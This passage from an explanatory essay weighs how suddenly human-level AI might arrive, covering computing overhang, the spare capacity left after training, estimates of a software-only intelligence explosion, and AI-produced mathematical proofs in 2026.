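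But a data centre that is already running one AI can switch to a better one, and if the better one earns more, its owner can outbid the other users. The arrival is smooth because the new AI is only slightly better than the one it replaces. If a large jump in ability did come after years of profitable partial systems, more hardware would be available for the new AI than if those systems had never existed, because their profits would have paid for the extra hardware.

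Human-level AI could also arrive smoothly if the first version is inefficient. Suppose it needs all of a large machine with 1,000 times the computing power of a brain, so its owners can run only one copy. If better methods cut the computing required by a factor of three each year, roughly the recent rate that Scott Alexander reported, the owners will need a little over six years to fit 1,000 copies on the same machine. At a factor of ten each year, Epoch AI's best guess, they will need three years. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect an inefficient first version, since designers who want general intelligence as early as possible will accept one. The arrival would be less smooth if the AI were good at making its own program more efficient.

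So human-level AI could arrive late but smoothly, and Sandberg's argument works best for someone who expects a discovery that is both sudden and efficient.

Heavy spending on computing power has probably made one cause of sudden progress less likely. In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined a company giving a project 100 times as much computing power after an exciting result. Leading projects now use so much that few companies could quickly increase it 100-fold. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the overhang of available computing power is plausibly low now compared with what it may be later. It could grow if new technology or much more funding suddenly increased the supply, or if governments banned large training runs while chips kept improving.

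### The surplus that training leaves

Even if human-level AI arrives gradually, there will be spare hardware of a different kind, because the computers that train an AI can run it afterwards. By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about three times as much computing to learn from a word as to write one, and it learns from trillions of words, while a user usually wants a few hundred.

For example, suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion words in 100 days. If the same computers then ran the finished model with the same efficiency, it could write 30 trillion words in the next 100 days, or 300 billion a day. If a person thinks through 30,000 words in a working day, that is as many words as ten million people think through in a day.

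For a model of a given size, the surplus grows with the amount of training, but in practice it is smaller than the example suggests. Computers often write text less efficiently than they learn from it, and many current models reason at length before they answer. If each useful thought took 1,000 attempts, the example's ten million people would become ten thousand. The company also needs computers to serve customers and develop its next model.

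The surplus also need not cause a sudden change. Owners could already run many copies of the previous model, so if it was nearly as good, the new one adds only a small improvement. But that improvement could matter a great deal if it lets the new model do something the old one could not, such as carry out AI research without human help. Millions of copies might then start doing it in the same week.

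### A better method still to be found

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, currently defends Yudkowsky's idea that a few insights will be decisive. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that larger language models will not lead to AI that surpasses people at everything. He expects such AI to come from a different learning method, closer to the brain's, that nobody has found yet. He thinks that once researchers have a version that does anything impressive, they will need little further work and comparatively little computing power to go far beyond human ability.

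If Byrnes is right, the smooth progress of language models is weak evidence of how suddenly the decisive AI will arrive, because that AI will use a different method. The data centres built for language models would become the overhang. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations per second, can do 10^20 operations per second in total. If a human-level mind needs 10^14 operations per second, as Moravec estimated for the brain, that data centre could run a million of them. At Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17, it could run a thousand.

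The human brain is good evidence that such a method exists, since people learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs, but it is weaker evidence that the method would go from unimpressive to superhuman in one step. Neural networks took years to spread after AlexNet, and the Transformer took years to spread after it was introduced. In both cases, though, the largest gains had to wait for bigger computers, which would already exist for the method Byrnes has in mind.

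Christiano's argument applies here too, since an early version that did something useful would attract money and competitors. Byrnes has to assume that such a version would not look useful until very near the end. This makes his view hard to test in advance, because he would expect to see no sign of the new method.

### Whether better software could be enough

A sudden change might also come without a new method, if AI systems took over AI research and kept improving existing methods. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked what would happen to Moore's law if computers did the research. The recent debate is over the narrower question of whether AI could improve itself explosively without new hardware.

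The answer depends largely on *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research on it doubles. *r* relates *e* and *s* in Shulman's 2008 equation. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers they can run. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much new research as the last, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes the same time. The doublings speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

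| *r* | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Doublings in the first year, if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 2 |
| 1 | The same | 4 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 5 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | Unlimited, since the formula reaches infinity in under eight months |

Davidson's median estimate of *r* is 1.2. He treats *r* as equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, which implies a 58 per cent chance that it is above 1. He started from an estimate of 1.7 and lowered it because he expects *r* to fall as progress continues.

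The rate at which *r* falls matters as much as its starting value. One of Davidson's figures is a drop in *r* of 0.17 for every tenfold improvement in software. At that rate, *r* would fall from 1.2 to 1 after about a 15-fold improvement, or four doublings. Progress would then stop accelerating, though it could still be very fast.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) predicts an explosion of about this limited kind. It gives roughly a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year. A summary of the paper puts the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 per cent.

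The philosopher David Thorstad is much more sceptical. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, as fish do once people have caught the ones near the surface. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept Moore's law going by spending far more on it.

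But falling productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 times in those years, while research grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That makes *r* about 5 for chips, far above the threshold. If chips could have done all the research on chips, progress would have accelerated even though each idea was harder to find. But that research needed factories and physical experiments as well as thinking.

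Thorstad makes a stronger point about how long rapid growth lasts. A model from 1960 fitted the world's population growth up to then and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A formula that reaches infinity will fail at some point, so the important question is how much growth happens before it does.

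AI research has its own version of the factory problem, because researchers have to test their ideas on computers. If a million AI researchers share the machines that a thousand used before, each has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. In 1998 Hanson asked Moravec how AI would progress with fewer researchers and more computing power for each. A software-only explosion would need the opposite arrangement, many researchers with little computing power each, to work well, and past progress is a poor guide to whether it would. Developers found their best methods while their computing power was growing quickly, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable methods helped more on larger machines. Estimates of *r* from those years may therefore be too high if the hardware stays the same.

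### Machines as a source of insights

AI can now supply new ideas in mathematics, a job that people who thought AI progress depended on new ideas had assumed humans would have to do. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI's AI also proved that randomness adds no power to programs with very little memory.

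These results are strong evidence against the idea that computing power can only speed up methods people already have. They also fit Aaronson's earlier observation that mathematicians could not tell how far off a great proof was, because the timing of the insights was still hard to predict even though a machine produced them.

The proofs also came in a burst, which does not necessarily mean that the AI had suddenly improved. Because a proof either works or doesn't, an AI whose ability rises steadily may prove no famous conjectures for years and then several in a few months, once it is good enough. Yudkowsky was right that smooth underlying progress can have abrupt results.

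Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for machines because a program can check a finished proof quickly and with little computing power, whereas an idea for a better AI may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it works. An insight can also be deep without being immediately useful. In October OpenAI published a faster way of multiplying very large matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time, and in November it published a proof that no method can have a better exponent. The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices get larger but leaves out fixed overheads, so the proof alone does not make any AI cheaper to run. Engineers would still have to find the many small improvements that Hanson emphasized.

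Informed people still disagree about how far AI's success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and cites the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. The researcher Ege Erdil expects progress to take longer. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

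If AI turns out to be as inventive in AI research as in mathematics, Byrnes could be right that a method is missing but wrong to treat language models as separate from it, because they might discover it. The data centres where they did so could also run the new method, so people might have very little time between learning of it and facing many AIs that used it.
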